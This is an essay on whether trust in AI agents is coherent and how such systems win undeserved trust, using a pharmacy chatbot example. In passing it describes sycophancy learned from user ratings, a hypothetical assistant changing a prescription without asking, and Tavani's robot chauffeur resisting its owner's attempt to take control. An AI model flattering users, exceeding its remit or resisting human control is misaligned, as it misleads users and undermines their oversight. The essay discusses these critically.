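# How artificial agents can win trust they do not deserve, and whether trust in them is a coherent notion

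## Trust, reliance and misplaced trust

Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists all study trust in artificial agents. An artificial agent is a software system or robot that acts or converses with some independence, such as a chatbot or a care robot in a nursing home. The term does not imply that the system has a mind or can be held morally responsible. People act on the output of such systems in matters of health, money and work. Some trust a system that does not deserve it and others refuse to trust one that does, but most of the worry is about people who trust too much.

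Suppose a woman who has just started a blood-pressure drug asks the chat assistant on a pharmacy's website whether she can take ibuprofen with it. The page looks like a hospital's, and the assistant uses her first name and says it hopes she feels better soon. It answers yes immediately and without hedging, so she takes the tablet. She has never checked the assistant's answers against a leaflet or a pharmacist's advice, and she would have believed this one just as readily if half of its answers were wrong.

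The woman relies on the assistant, meaning that she acts on the expectation that it will perform. Reliance involves no view of motives or duties, and she relies on her bathroom scales in the same way. Trust is an attitude that involves something more, and philosophers dispute what. Trustworthiness is a property of the assistant, namely whatever would make it deserve her trust in this particular matter. The matter has to be specified because an assistant that is excellent on opening hours may be poor on drug interactions. The hospital look, the first name and the confident answer are trustworthiness cues, which are features that people take, correctly or not, as signs of trustworthiness. If she hears concern in the remark about feeling better, that is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human traits to something that is not human.

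Between people, cues like these are often reliable. Masotti, in *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents*, imagines a driver who has broken down on a deserted road. One stranger offers help with a warm smile and a concerned tone, another offers the same help in a monotone with a blank face, and the driver will more readily trust the first. Masotti thinks this is reasonable, because people who show compassion usually do care. He also assumes that current artificial agents have no emotions. If he is right, a warm sentence from the pharmacy's assistant is no evidence of care.

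### What trust adds to reliance

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) distinguished trust from reliance, and most later philosophers start from that distinction. She describes a shop where someone has deliberately poisoned some of the food. Customers may keep buying there because they have nowhere else to go, relying on other people's fear of the new security guards to keep the food safe. But they no longer trust, because trust, on Baier's account, is reliance on other people's goodwill rather than on their habits, fears or other motives that someone with ill will could also have. She therefore first defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will", or to a lack of goodwill.

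Trust also differs from reliance in that it can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, still less betrayed them. Someone who tells a friend a secret and then hears it from a stranger can complain of betrayal. Much of the argument about machines begins with whether the woman at the pharmacy's website could have that kind of complaint against the assistant, or only the kind she might have against a faulty thermometer.

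Baier adds that people trust someone *with* something, and give that person limited discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple because he thinks it would look better acts in an untrustworthy way, however much goodwill he has. An assistant that answered the question about ibuprofen and then changed the woman's prescription order without asking would fail her in much the same way.

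Onora O'Neill objected that a patient may trust a doctor simply for her professionalism, not her goodwill, and Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* reports that most theorists have since given up Baier's emphasis on goodwill. Relying on someone's goodwill also seems not to be enough for trust, since Richard Holton's confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. This leaves the formula that trust is reliance "plus some extra factor", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* takes from Katherine Hawley.

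Several accounts of what trust adds to reliance involve responsibility. For Holton, to trust people is to treat them as answerable for what they do and to be ready to feel betrayed by them. Margaret Urban Walker builds on this view, arguing that someone who trusts others expects them to act as they should and doesn't merely predict that they will. In Hawley's own account, trusting someone to do something means only believing that they are committed to doing it and will do it, whatever their motive.

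Russell Hardin describes trust as encapsulated interest, meaning that A trusts B because B values their relationship and therefore has his own reasons to take A's interests into account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well only because he wants to keep them near enough to fantasise about. They can rely on this treatment, but they would not call him trustworthy if they knew his motive. Other philosophers think trust includes an expectation that the other person shares one's values.

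Each of these candidates requires something different of a machine. Hardin thought that his own requirement excluded machines. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, quotes him as saying that he would not trust "a fully programmed automaton", even one that could find out his interests and try to serve them, though he might come to rely on it heavily. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, does not accept the formula itself, and treats trust as a primitive stance that comes before any justified belief and that people take towards objects and surroundings as well as each other.

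### Misplaced trust and unwarranted trust

Masotti defines trust as misplaced if and only if the trustee is not trustworthy, so the woman's reasons for trusting the assistant are irrelevant. If the assistant is good at drug interactions, and if that is enough for trustworthiness (which some philosophers deny), her trust is well placed. But her trust is still flawed, because she would have trusted a bad assistant just as much.

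*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes warranted from unwarranted trust. It defines a contract as any specific behaviour that a user expects of a system, such as correct answers about drug interactions. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping that contract. A user trusts the system to keep the contract if she perceives it as trustworthy, sees some risk in relying on it, and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Her trust is *warranted* if the system's trustworthiness causes it, and *unwarranted* otherwise.

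The test for this causal claim is whether the woman's trust would change if the assistant's capability changed while the page design and tone stayed the same. If so, her trust is warranted. If not, it depends on something other than capability. The paper's own example is a user who trusts a model because of its well-made interface. Good interfaces and good models often occur together, because a large budget pays for both, so the interface is some evidence of the model's quality. But it does not make the model good, and if someone quietly degraded the model, the user would trust it just as much. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy.

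Adding a second user to the pharmacy example produces all four combinations of trustworthiness and warrant. This user is a hospital pharmacist who checks twenty of the assistant's answers against a reference work every Friday and would stop using it after a bad batch. The assistant is reliable until its provider installs a faulty update one Monday. The table shows which combination applies to each user before the update and on the day after it.

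| | The pharmacist, who checks every Friday | The woman, who goes by look and tone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the update, assistant reliable | Well placed and warranted | Well placed but unwarranted |
| Tuesday, assistant unreliable | Misplaced; warranted on one wording of the definition | Misplaced and unwarranted |

Before the update, both users get correct answers, and their experience of the system is the same. As Jacovi and colleagues note, people can place unwarranted trust in a trustworthy system, and in that case the system will still do what they trust it to do. After the faulty update, the pharmacist's trust lasts until Friday at the latest, while the woman's could continue indefinitely.

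The pharmacist's entry for Tuesday is the difficult one, because Jacovi and colleagues word their definition of warranted trust in two ways that give different answers. If warranted trust must be "caused by trustworthiness", his trust no longer qualifies, because the assistant is no longer trustworthy. On this wording, no one could ever have warranted trust in an untrustworthy system. If it is enough that changing the assistant's capability could change his trust, his trust still qualifies, and he was just unlucky in his timing. This looser wording seems more useful, since it separates a person with a sound method from a person with none.

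But the paper requires only that such a change be "theoretically possible", and even the woman would stop trusting an assistant that began to answer in gibberish. Taken literally, this requirement makes almost all trust warranted. The paper also proposes an experiment, which is better because it treats warranted trust as a matter of degree. Experimenters measure a user's trust, handicap the model or replace it with one that is always right, and then measure the trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted.

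Jacovi and colleagues distinguish two ways the woman's trust could become warranted. Intrinsic trust comes from following the system's actual reasoning and seeing that it matches one's idea of good reasoning, which is little use to her because she doesn't know how a pharmacist reasons. Extrinsic trust comes from the system's behaviour, through test results, its track record in use or the word of an expert who has examined it. An expert's word is probably her best hope, but it leaves her with the older problem of deciding which experts to trust.

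Warranted trust is also different from *justified* trust, which in philosophy usually means trust that rests on good evidence. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who receives reports on a trustee's performance, not knowing that they are forged and far too favourable. This person's trust is justified but misplaced. It also fails the causal test, because the forger can keep the reports favourable however the trustee performs. Trust can also be well placed but unjustified, as when someone picks the right level of trust by luck.

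### Manipulation, persuasion, error and overreliance

Manipulating trust means raising or steering it by bypassing or misleading a person's judgement of trustworthiness. A forged report misleads that judgement by giving the reader false evidence. A caring tone can bypass it altogether, so that the woman never considers how often the assistant is right.

Honest persuasion may raise trust just as much, but it works through the person's judgement. A pharmacy that published the assistant's error rate on drug interactions, and explained how the rate was measured, would give the woman evidence to weigh, and a worse figure next year could lower her trust. Baier proposed that proper trust should survive both parties becoming aware of it. For doubtful cues, a similar and useful check is whether the woman's trust would survive her learning why the designers chose that tone.

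A wrong answer is not in itself manipulation. If an assistant gives a user wrong information about ibuprofen, she may be hurt because she trusted it, but the mistake didn't create her trust. If she notices the mistake, she will probably trust the assistant less.

Overreliance means relying on a system more than its performance justifies. Misplaced trust is one of several causes. Baltes and colleagues criticise software researchers who measure trust by how often programmers accept machine-written code. Programmers also accept code because they are short of time, and many adopt these tools while distrusting their accuracy. A programmer who pastes in code she suspects is faulty because a deadline is an hour away may be relying on the tool too much, but no one has manipulated her trust, and she may have very little of it.

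Philosophers dispute whether manipulation requires intent, which a confidence trickster plainly has. If intent is necessary, a system without intentions cannot manipulate anyone, though the people who design and run it can use it to manipulate others. Jacovi and colleagues hold that an automated system has no real intent, which would mean that the manipulator is always a person.

Manipulation can instead be defined by how the influence works, without reference to intent. Suppose a developer trains an assistant on its users' ratings, the users give high marks to answers that agree with them, and the assistant ends up flattering them at the cost of accuracy, which researchers call sycophancy. Nobody intended to bypass the users' judgement, but the training rewarded answers that did. Calling this manipulation requires a definition without intent, but such a definition may cover too much, including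 a pharmacy's web page that inspires confidence because it is tidy. One way to exclude the page is to say that the assistant flatters users because flattery won approval, whereas the page is tidy for other reasons. This distinction would no longer exclude the page if the pharmacy had tested ten designs and kept the one that visitors believed most.

### Two questions about undeserved trust

The pharmacy case raises the factual question of how a system can produce trust it does not deserve, whether through its cues, its operators' purposes or behaviour it acquires in training. It also raises the conceptual question of whether "deserved trust" makes sense for a machine at all. The answers affect each other. An assistant that is reliably right about drug interactions is trustworthy on that subject under the definition Jacovi and colleagues use. Masotti reviews accounts on which trustworthiness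 takes more than reliability, such as the right motives, shared values or a response to the other person's reliance, and concludes that most current systems are not trustworthy on any of these accounts. On those accounts, the woman's trust was misplaced even before the faulty update, when every answer was correct.

There are three main positions on trust in machines. Hatherley, and Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, hold that it is a category mistake, because the concept of trust cannot apply to something that has no goodwill and cannot bear responsibility, so people can only rely on a machine. Others hold that people can trust artificial agents, rightly or wrongly; for Nguyen, one form of trust is relying on a thing without questioning it, as a climber can trust a rope. The third position is that the trust at issue is trust in the organisation behind the machine. Schneier (2025), in *AI and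 Trust*, argues that people miss this because they use one word both for trust between persons and for the social trust that laws and technologies sustain, and so mistake a corporation's service for a friend.

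## The view that trust in machines is a category mistake

Someone who asks what colour the number seven is makes a category mistake, because numbers are not the kind of thing that has a colour. Some philosophers think that talk of trusting machines involves the same mistake. A swindler is untrustworthy, but they think a machine can be neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. If they are right, the pharmacy's assistant may be reliable or unreliable about drug interactions, but it can neither deserve the woman's trust nor fail to deserve it. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023), which rejects this view, compares the supposed mistake to ascribing emotions to tables.

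The view that trust in machines is a category mistake predates chat assistants. Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, traces it to the distinction between trust and reliance that philosophers took from Baier, and quotes Karen Jones, who wrote in 1996 that "trusting is not an attitude that we can adopt toward machinery". The view became a subject of public dispute in 2019, when an official European body made trustworthy AI its goal.

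### The European guidelines

The European Commission set up an independent High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence in June 2018. It asked the group for ethics guidelines and for policy and investment recommendations (Smuha 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group presented the final guidelines on 8 April 2019. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *AI as a digital asset*, lists the guidelines' seven requirements: human oversight, technical safety, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. None of them involves crediting a machine with goodwill, and several are demands on the people who build and run it.

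AlgorithmWatch's *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* (2019) had already criticised the draft. The best-known criticism of the final text came from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, a member of the group. In an opinion piece that week, *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he called the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He added that good, robust AI will help an untrustworthy corporation or government behave unethically more effectively.

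Metzinger also accused the group of serving industry. He called the story of trustworthy AI "a bedtime story for tomorrow's customers", and he and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, later described its few ethicists as "a fig leaf". Freiman rightly separates this charge from the conceptual one, since the concept could be sound or nonsense regardless of how much influence companies had over the group. Metzinger still considered the guidelines the best text in the world on the subject. In a 2021 interview with the German magazine *Forschung & Lehre*, he called the basic European idea exactly right and described the plan as making ethically trustworthy technology Europe's selling point against the United States and China.

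### Ryan's argument

Ryan develops the conceptual objection in detail against the guidelines. The expert group wanted "all actors and processes" in a system's life cycle to be trustworthy, and he takes this to cover the technology as well as its designers and the organisations that use it. He accepts that people can trust designers and organisations, but denies that they can trust the technology. He limits his claim to narrow AI, systems for specific or limited tasks, because he regards general AI as speculative.

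Ryan sorts theories of trust into three accounts. On the rational account, to trust someone is just to predict that they will do something. The affective account adds the goodwill that Baier required, and the normative account adds Walker's expectation that people will act as they should and be responsible if they don't. The table shows what each account requires when A trusts B, and which of these requirements he thinks AI can meet.

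| Requirement | Rational | Affective | Normative | Can AI meet it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A is confident that B will do it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A believes B is competent | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A is vulnerable to what B does | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A may feel betrayed if B fails | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| B has the right motive | None needed | Goodwill towards A | Commitment to A | No |

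Confidence, competence and vulnerability are no obstacle to trusting AI. Many people are nervous of AI, but Ryan supposes people were once nervous of trains and telephones too. Competence is an engineering problem, and engineers have already turned the weak chess programs of the early 1990s into very strong ones. A passenger in a self-driving car is plainly vulnerable to it.

Ryan argues that only full moral agents can betray anyone. When a computer won't start, a lift is out of order or a dog tears up the couch while its owner is at work, he says, people may be disappointed but can't justly feel betrayed. He also discusses a story by the ethicist Herman Tavani, who imagines riding in an autonomous car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, but the robot refuses to drive through a red light and resists when Tavani tries to take control. Tavani feels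 let down but concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its programming left it no alternative. Ryan concludes that Tavani had misplaced his trust.

The affective account also requires a motive. Ryan follows Jones, who holds that when people trust someone, they expect her to be moved by the thought that they are counting on her. Engineers can give a system goals and make it imitate emotional reactions, but Ryan holds that nothing matters to an agent without conscious feelings. On this view, even if the pharmacy's assistant gave the woman the safest possible answer, it would not have been moved by her need.

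On the normative account, the trustee has to be someone people can blame. A friend who promises to keep a secret must understand the promise and be free to break it when he should, for instance if the secret is where a kidnapped politician is being held. If he breaks it for no good reason, he deserves blame. Hatherley observes that when an AI system misdiagnoses a patient, people blame its designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital rather than the system.

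AI does meet the rational account in full, but Ryan argues that this account does not describe trust. In his version of the bad employer case, the man treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his conduct, so on the rational account they can trust him, which Ryan thinks is plainly wrong. Following O'Neill, he adds that trust does not track evidence as predictions do. Competent people with the same records should agree about how reliable someone is, but nobody expects them all to trust him equally. People who agree to an amnesty may also have to trust others with a bad record.

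Hatherley reaches the same conclusion with the example of a burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday and counts on her to do it again. The burglar relies on her, but he doesn't trust her in the way that a chronically ill man trusts the doctor who has looked after him for fifteen years. These cases show that predicting what a person will do isn't enough to count as trusting them. But the cases all concern people, and the dispute is over whether a machine has to pass the same test.

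Tavani and Jeff Buechner made another case for trust in AI, arguing that people can trust mixed networks of humans and artificial agents, such as the one behind an eBay auction. Ryan replies that bidders trust eBay and its staff to deal fairly with them but only rely on the website to work. Adding more software to the network doesn't turn that reliance into trust.

### What the wrong word might cost

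Ryan thinks that calling a reliable machine trustworthy undermines the value of trust between people, anthropomorphises AI, and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use it.

He says little about how the word would harm trust between people. Hatherley gives an example from medicine. If AI systems become better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will be obliged to defer to them, and patients will in effect be relying on a machine. The patients may get better diagnoses but lose some of what they had with a doctor who cared about them. This is a real loss, but it comes from handing diagnosis over to a machine, and it would be just as great if everyone called the system "reliable".

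The charge of anthropomorphism is more about the word "trust". Telling people to trust a system suggests that there is someone there to trust, and some companies now say so outright. In the University of Lucerne's *AI Is Nobody's Friend* (2025), the ethicist Peter Kirchschlaeger criticises technology companies for selling "AI friends", arguing that a system without emotional intelligence or moral capability cannot be a friend. *Why AI Cannot Be Trusted* (2025), a column on the website QOSHE, argues that people who promote AI products that "clients can trust" misunderstand trust. Rehak's *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) critically examines popular narratives about AI, including those of agency and autonomy. These pieces show that the worry is still current, but they add little to Ryan's argument.

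Ryan's most practical objection concerns responsibility. Andreas Matthias had argued in 2004 that no one has enough control over a learning machine to answer for what it does. Ryan replies that a carmaker whose automated driving system caused a crash could not escape responsibility by pointing to the car's autonomy. If it could, he thinks, it would probably develop its cars faster and people would be less safe. *AI vs "AI"*, from *Technology and Society*, makes a similar complaint that, in marketing, the people who call AI trustworthy also describe it as "beyond the control" of its creators once it has left the shop floor.

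Yet the expert group made accountability one of its seven requirements, and Ryan quotes its call for accountability mechanisms with approval. If the phrase "trustworthy AI" does weaken responsibility, that is contrary to the stated aims of the group that made it popular. Ryan also gives no measurements of this effect.

### Accountability instead of trust

In *No One Should Trust AI* (2018), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson makes both a conceptual and a practical argument. She defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party doesn't know for certain what the other will do but believes any promises the other makes. She describes AI as a set of techniques for developing software, whose only possible peers are other such techniques. Since these do not trust anything, she concludes that no one can trust AI.

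A small child trusts a parent, though they are hardly peers, so Bryson can't rule out trust in machines just because machines aren't our peers. She could reply that all humans are peers in her sense, but then her definition excludes machines by stipulation.

Her practical argument doesn't depend on this definition. She thinks no one should *need* to trust an AI system, because engineers can build it so that people know how likely it is to do its task and can hold someone to account when it causes damage. Many people say learning systems are too complex for this. Bryson answers that societies have held banks and governments to account for centuries, although the brains of the people who run them are far harder to inspect than software. She wrote in 2018 that after every death involving a driverless car, the public knew within a week what the car had perceived and why it had acted as it did.

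She therefore wants developers to log who wrote which code, when and why, to document their testing, and to be liable unless they can prove they took this care. She also opposes making AI systems legal persons. The law deters people because they suffer when they lose property, liberty or status, and a system that cannot suffer in this way would be "the ultimate shell company" for owners avoiding their obligations.

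Bryson summarised the argument on her website, in *Posts in 2018*, writing that accountability would give people "certain knowledge of who's at fault". That would help the woman after a bad answer about ibuprofen, and it would give the pharmacy a reason to be careful. But while the woman is deciding whether to take the tablet, she needs to know how often the assistant is wrong. Bryson's alternative to trust works for the woman only if someone measures this and tells her.

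### Reliability as the goal

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, ask what people need to know about a system if they are not going to trust it. They suggest that most rival theories of what trust adds to reliance share a moral appraisal, in which people who trust someone expect her to do the right thing for the right reasons. A trustworthy data scientist, for example, makes sure that her sample represents the population because this avoids bias. Reliability can even count against someone, as with an immoral cousin who reliably behaves immorally.

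Dorsch and Deroy use Allan Gibbard's distinction between following a rule and following a norm to argue that AI cannot act for the right reasons. Jupiter follows the laws of physics, whereas a child may decide not to steal because stealing is wrong. Animals fall in between. Two dogs that meet on neutral ground go through an elaborate ritual that neither chose, but that emotion moves them to follow. For a rule to count as a norm, the agent must either feel it or understand it. Dorsch and Deroy argue that current AI does neither. They say it cannot represent a norm *as* a norm, and it has no body whose internal balance it must regulate to survive, which they think emotion requires. A system that updates its model to comply with a moral rule is therefore closer to Jupiter than to the child. This step depends on contestable theories of understanding and emotion, though many critics of the overall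 view would grant the conclusion for today's systems.

They also claim that morally trustworthy AI would be no help even if someone could build it. Their example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores calls alleging child mistreatment by how likely child welfare services are to be involved with the case in the long term. An investigation is mandatory above a threshold score. In all other cases a human screener decides, using the score as one piece of information, and she has difficulty telling when it is wrong. If the tool had emotions and reported that fear, not sadness, had led it to score a case at 15 out of 20, she still wouldn't know whether 15 was right. Replacing the tool with a morally perfect person might not help either, because that person might not know what predicts abuse.

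Dorsch and Deroy would give the screener a second number showing how reliable the score is. She should give more weight to a score of 18 with 80% confidence than to the same score with 20% confidence. The tool could also show what its confidence depends on, for example that it would fall sharply if a parent's recent drug charges were not in the file. Dorsch and Deroy cite experiments in which such numbers helped people decide when to rely on a system.

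One of their examples of a suitable number is a poor choice. They suggest the F1-score, which combines a model's precision *P* (the share of the cases it flags that are real) with its recall *R* (the share of real cases that it flags):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

This measures performance over a whole set of test cases, so it would be the same for every call the screener takes, but she needs a probability for the call in front of her. The Allegheny tool's method, logistic regression, can supply one, as they also mention.

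Dorsch and Deroy think trust is still useful where there is no track record. If you let your partner cut your hair for the first time, you can't rely on a history of good haircuts. You trust your partner to be careful out of respect for how you would feel about a careless job. Dorsch and Deroy think the systems they have in mind need not lack a track record, because engineers train them on cases with known answers. But this dependence on known answers limits their claim that reliability is enough. A customer can ask the pharmacy's assistant about drug interactions, which have known answers, but she can also ask it something that nobody ever tested it on. She then has no track record to rely on, and if Dorsch and Deroy are right, she can't rely on the assistant's good character either.

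Some who hold this view propose that scientists and policymakers use "trustworthy" only when it means something more than "reliable". Some critics think it trivial to point out that AI can't be trustworthy. Those who hold the view answer that calling AI trustworthy misinforms people and could eventually make them mistrust science. Freiman accepts much of the criticism of the term but expects the term to survive, since the United States, China and the European Union were all building legislation on it by 2022.

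### What the view implies about manipulation

If no one can properly trust a machine, then, as Ryan says, all trust in AI is misplaced. Any design that encourages people to trust a machine therefore leads them towards a mistake. When the pharmacy's assistant uses the woman's first name and hopes she feels better soon, it gives the impression that it wishes her well. On this view that impression is false whether the assistant is right about drug interactions 60% or 99.9% of the time, so a designer who sets out to create it is misleading her. Publishing an error rate encourages only reliance, and Ryan, Bryson, and Dorsch and Deroy would not object to it.

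This view identifies a wrong that tests of accuracy would miss. A company could run a warm and accurate assistant for years and then use people's affection for it to sell them supplements they don't need. But on this view, trusting a charming assistant is the same mistake whether the assistant is nearly always right or often wrong, although only the second is likely to put the woman in hospital. Its holders have to bring in reliability to distinguish the two cases. They would also say that the hospital pharmacist who checks the assistant every Friday makes no mistake, provided that he doesn't credit it with goodwill. They would call his attitude well-founded reliance, whereas Jacovi and colleagues would call it warranted trust.

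Friendly design does not always mislead people. Someone can enjoy an assistant's tone as she might enjoy the dialogue in a novel, without forming the false belief that anyone cares about her.

### Ordinary speech and demanding definitions

One objection to the view that trust in machines is a category mistake is that people commonly say they trust objects such as their bathroom scales. Zanotti and colleagues note that people also say they rely on their cardiologist, so everyday usage is a poor guide to the difference between trust and reliance. Freiman reports a stronger form of the objection from Braun, Bleher and Hummel, who argue that people trust prostheses, guide dogs and institutions, none of which are human.

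Ryan accepts that people can *say* they trust artefacts. Coeckelbergh holds that a robot can attract "quasi trust" simply by appearing to people as a social other, and Ryan replies that this is misplaced trust. His objection applies to only some of the people who say they trust machines. Someone who thinks the robot cares about him is mistaken, but a man who says he trusts his scales and means only that they are accurate has made no mistake.

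Ryan groups dogs with computers and lifts as things that can only disappoint, but a guide dog is a harder case because it is probably attached to its owner. Dorsch and Deroy grant that emotion guides animals in a way that it doesn't guide machines. A dog may then meet part of the affective account while failing the normative one, since no one can hold it morally responsible. If so, Metzinger was wrong to say that only humans can be trustworthy, but this wouldn't show that current AI can be trustworthy if it lacks feelings of any kind.

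The other objection is that the conclusion comes from the definition. Zanotti and colleagues set the argument out like this:

1. Something is trustworthy only if it has the right motives, has goodwill or adheres to moral obligations towards the person who trusts it.
2. AI systems lack motives, goodwill and moral obligations.
3. Therefore, AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

The argument is valid, and they accept the second premise for current systems. Whether it is sound then depends on the first premise, which anyone who holds the rational account will reject.

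Ryan could reply that the demanding definition isn't arbitrary. If trust is only prediction, it is hard to say how the burglar's attitude to the homeowner differs from the patient's attitude to his doctor. Zanotti and colleagues agree that this is a problem for the rational account. But Ryan considers three accounts of trust, and ruling one out doesn't show that the other two are the only alternatives. Nguyen treats trust as unquestioning reliance, which needs no goodwill, and Coliva rejects the idea that trust is reliance plus an extra factor. I think Ryan's argument supports a conditional conclusion: if trusting something means expecting goodwill or responsibility from it, then people who trust current AI are in error.

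Even then, "category mistake" seems too strong. It is a category mistake to say that the number seven has a colour, because nothing anyone could discover or build would give it one. But Dorsch and Deroy allow that AI may one day be able to reflect on norms, and Margit Sutrop, in a 2019 argument summarised by Freiman, accepts that people could trust a human-like AI. If some future machine could qualify for trust, then people who trust today's machines are making an ordinary factual mistake. They credit an assistant with goodwill it happens to lack, as a confidence trickster's victims credit him with goodwill.

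## The view that artificial agents can be trusted, rightly or wrongly

If the woman using the pharmacy's website is wrong about what the assistant is like, then someone who trusts a different assistant, or trusts this one in a different way, might be right. Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani, whose eBay example Ryan rejected, keep a demanding idea of trust that includes responsibility, but argue that a machine can meet it by standing in for responsible people. Other philosophers define trust as requiring neither goodwill nor responsibility. On either approach, people can trust an artificial agent, and they can be mistaken in doing so.

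### Why a track record is not enough

Under early definitions of trust in software, users should trust an agent to do a task again if it had done it in a high enough percentage of cases. Researchers disagreed only about the percentage. Buechner (2025), in *Some Circumstances Under Which It Is Rational for Human Agents Not to Trust Artificial Agents*, gives a counterexample. Jack has done a task every time Jill asked him to, and she knows nothing else about him. Buechner thinks she shouldn't trust him to do it again. Jack may have done it each time only because he felt like it, not to please her or because he owed it to her, so he might refuse tomorrow. The same worry arises if Jack and Jill are both programs.

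Buechner concludes that Jack must also be responsible for the task and know that he is, so that he can't excuse a failure by saying it wasn't his job. Buechner does not mean moral responsibility, because that would imply that Jack wrongs Jill every time he fails, even when the failure does her no harm. He also thinks responsibility is not enough, since Jack may accept his responsibilities and still be bad at meeting them.

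The example shows that a record is weak evidence when nobody knows what produced it, but not that responsibility is what's missing. An engineer who understands why a pump has never failed can reasonably expect it to work tomorrow, even though pumps have no responsibilities. Jill would also have better grounds if she learned that Jack's moods never change. A chat assistant has no moods, but its provider can update it overnight, and its record from before the update may then be as weak as Jack's.

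### The Buechner–Tavani model

Buechner and Tavani published their model in 2011. It has five postulates, in which A is the one who trusts and B is the one A trusts, and either may be a person or an artificial agent:

1. A has a normative expectation that B will do a certain thing.
2. B is responsible for doing what A normatively expects.
3. A is disposed to normatively expect that B will do it responsibly.
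4. A's normative expectation can be mistaken.
5. Once these conditions hold, A develops a disposition to trust B.

The fifth postulate uses the word "trust", so the list can't define trust for someone who doesn't already have the concept. It works better as a description of how trust arises. The fourth postulate allows for misplaced trust.

A statistical expectation is an estimate of how likely B is to do something. A normative expectation, as Buechner words it, adds the claim that A *should* have this expectation in the situation. This seems too weak. A forecaster should expect rain when the data make it likely, but she doesn't trust the clouds. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, reports a better version from Margaret Urban Walker, on which A expects something *of* B as well as expecting that it will happen. This version excludes the clouds,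 because the forecaster expects nothing of them. Buechner's wording doesn't, so the Buechner–Tavani model has to exclude them through its requirement that B be responsible.

But that requirement also seems to exclude software. Buechner and Tavani's solution is Walker's idea of diffuse default trust. Passengers at an airport trust mechanics they will never meet to have done their jobs properly. This trust is a *default* because passengers have it unless they have a reason not to, much as people assume a bird can fly until they learn it is a penguin. It is *diffuse* because it extends across the whole institution. Passengers trust the mechanics because they trust the personnel office to hire competent ones and a director to oversee that office.

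Within such a zone of trust, a machine can be a surrogate for people. Walker's example is a ticket machine, which stands in for the people who run the airline. Buechner extends this to software that handles a bank's transactions. He says that customers who entrust a payment to the software are really entrusting it to the bank's managers. The software doesn't need to understand responsibility, because the managers are legally and morally responsible. Similarly, the pharmacy's assistant could stand in for its pharmacists, and the woman could normatively expect a correct answer about ibuprofen without supposing that the assistant cares about her.

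On this model her trust is misplaced if the assistant isn't working properly, since Buechner holds that a broken machine is no longer a surrogate for anyone. It is also misplaced if the people behind the assistant are careless or dishonest, because the assistant has no responsibility of its own, or if she asks for something outside the institution's work. Buechner notes that nobody can use an airline's ticket machine to buy concert tickets. A pharmacy's assistant will probably try to answer a question about a tax return, though it may be just as unfit for the task.

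The condition that a surrogate must work properly is too strict. Buechner says an agent that makes bad inferences is not functioning properly and is therefore no longer a surrogate. But a human pharmacist who makes a mistake still represents the pharmacy, which is why the customer can complain to the pharmacy. If an artificial assistant stopped being a surrogate whenever it erred, the pharmacy would stop being responsible just when the customer needed it to be. The model works better if a faulty machine still counts as a surrogate, though a bad one.

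### Buechner's argument from the lack of a self

Buechner later decided that the model was incomplete. In 2020 he added postulates for self-trust by replacing B with A throughout the original five. A must normatively expect that A will do something, A must be responsible for it, and so on. He holds that no agent can trust others without trusting itself in this way.

One reason Buechner gives is that people change. Someone who couldn't trust her future self to do what she now thinks right could hardly trust other people to do it. He also thinks she must know what it is to be worthy of her own trust before she can judge whether anyone else is worthy of it. A reviewer objected that a man may be too ill to trust himself to drive and still trust a friend to drive. Buechner replies that this man still trusts himself to recognise when he is unfit to drive.

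In the 2025 paper Buechner claims that no artificial agent can have a self, or even a simulation of one. From this he infers that none can be conscious, take a first-person point of view or understand the words "I" and "me". He illustrates what would be missing with a story by the philosopher John Perry, who follows a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the leaking bag, until he realises that the bag is his own. The shop could announce ever more detailed descriptions of the shopper, but Perry won't fix the bag until he thinks "that's me". Buechner argues that a machine could have all the descriptions and never be able to think this. It could therefore know that the agent fitting some description is responsible for a task without knowing that *it* is responsible.

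Several premises of this argument are open to dispute:

- Buechner's argument that software cannot have a self is in an unpublished manuscript. Earlier in the 2025 paper he himself calls the question of whether digital agents can have mental qualities such as consciousness "currently irresolvable".
- He relies on Saul Kripke's argument that understanding "I" requires direct acquaintance with one's own self, and he accepts that some of his claims fall if Kripke is wrong.
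- He takes Hilary Putnam to have shown that there can be no computational account of human understanding, and says that philosophers have accepted this. Many philosophers still defend computational theories of mind.

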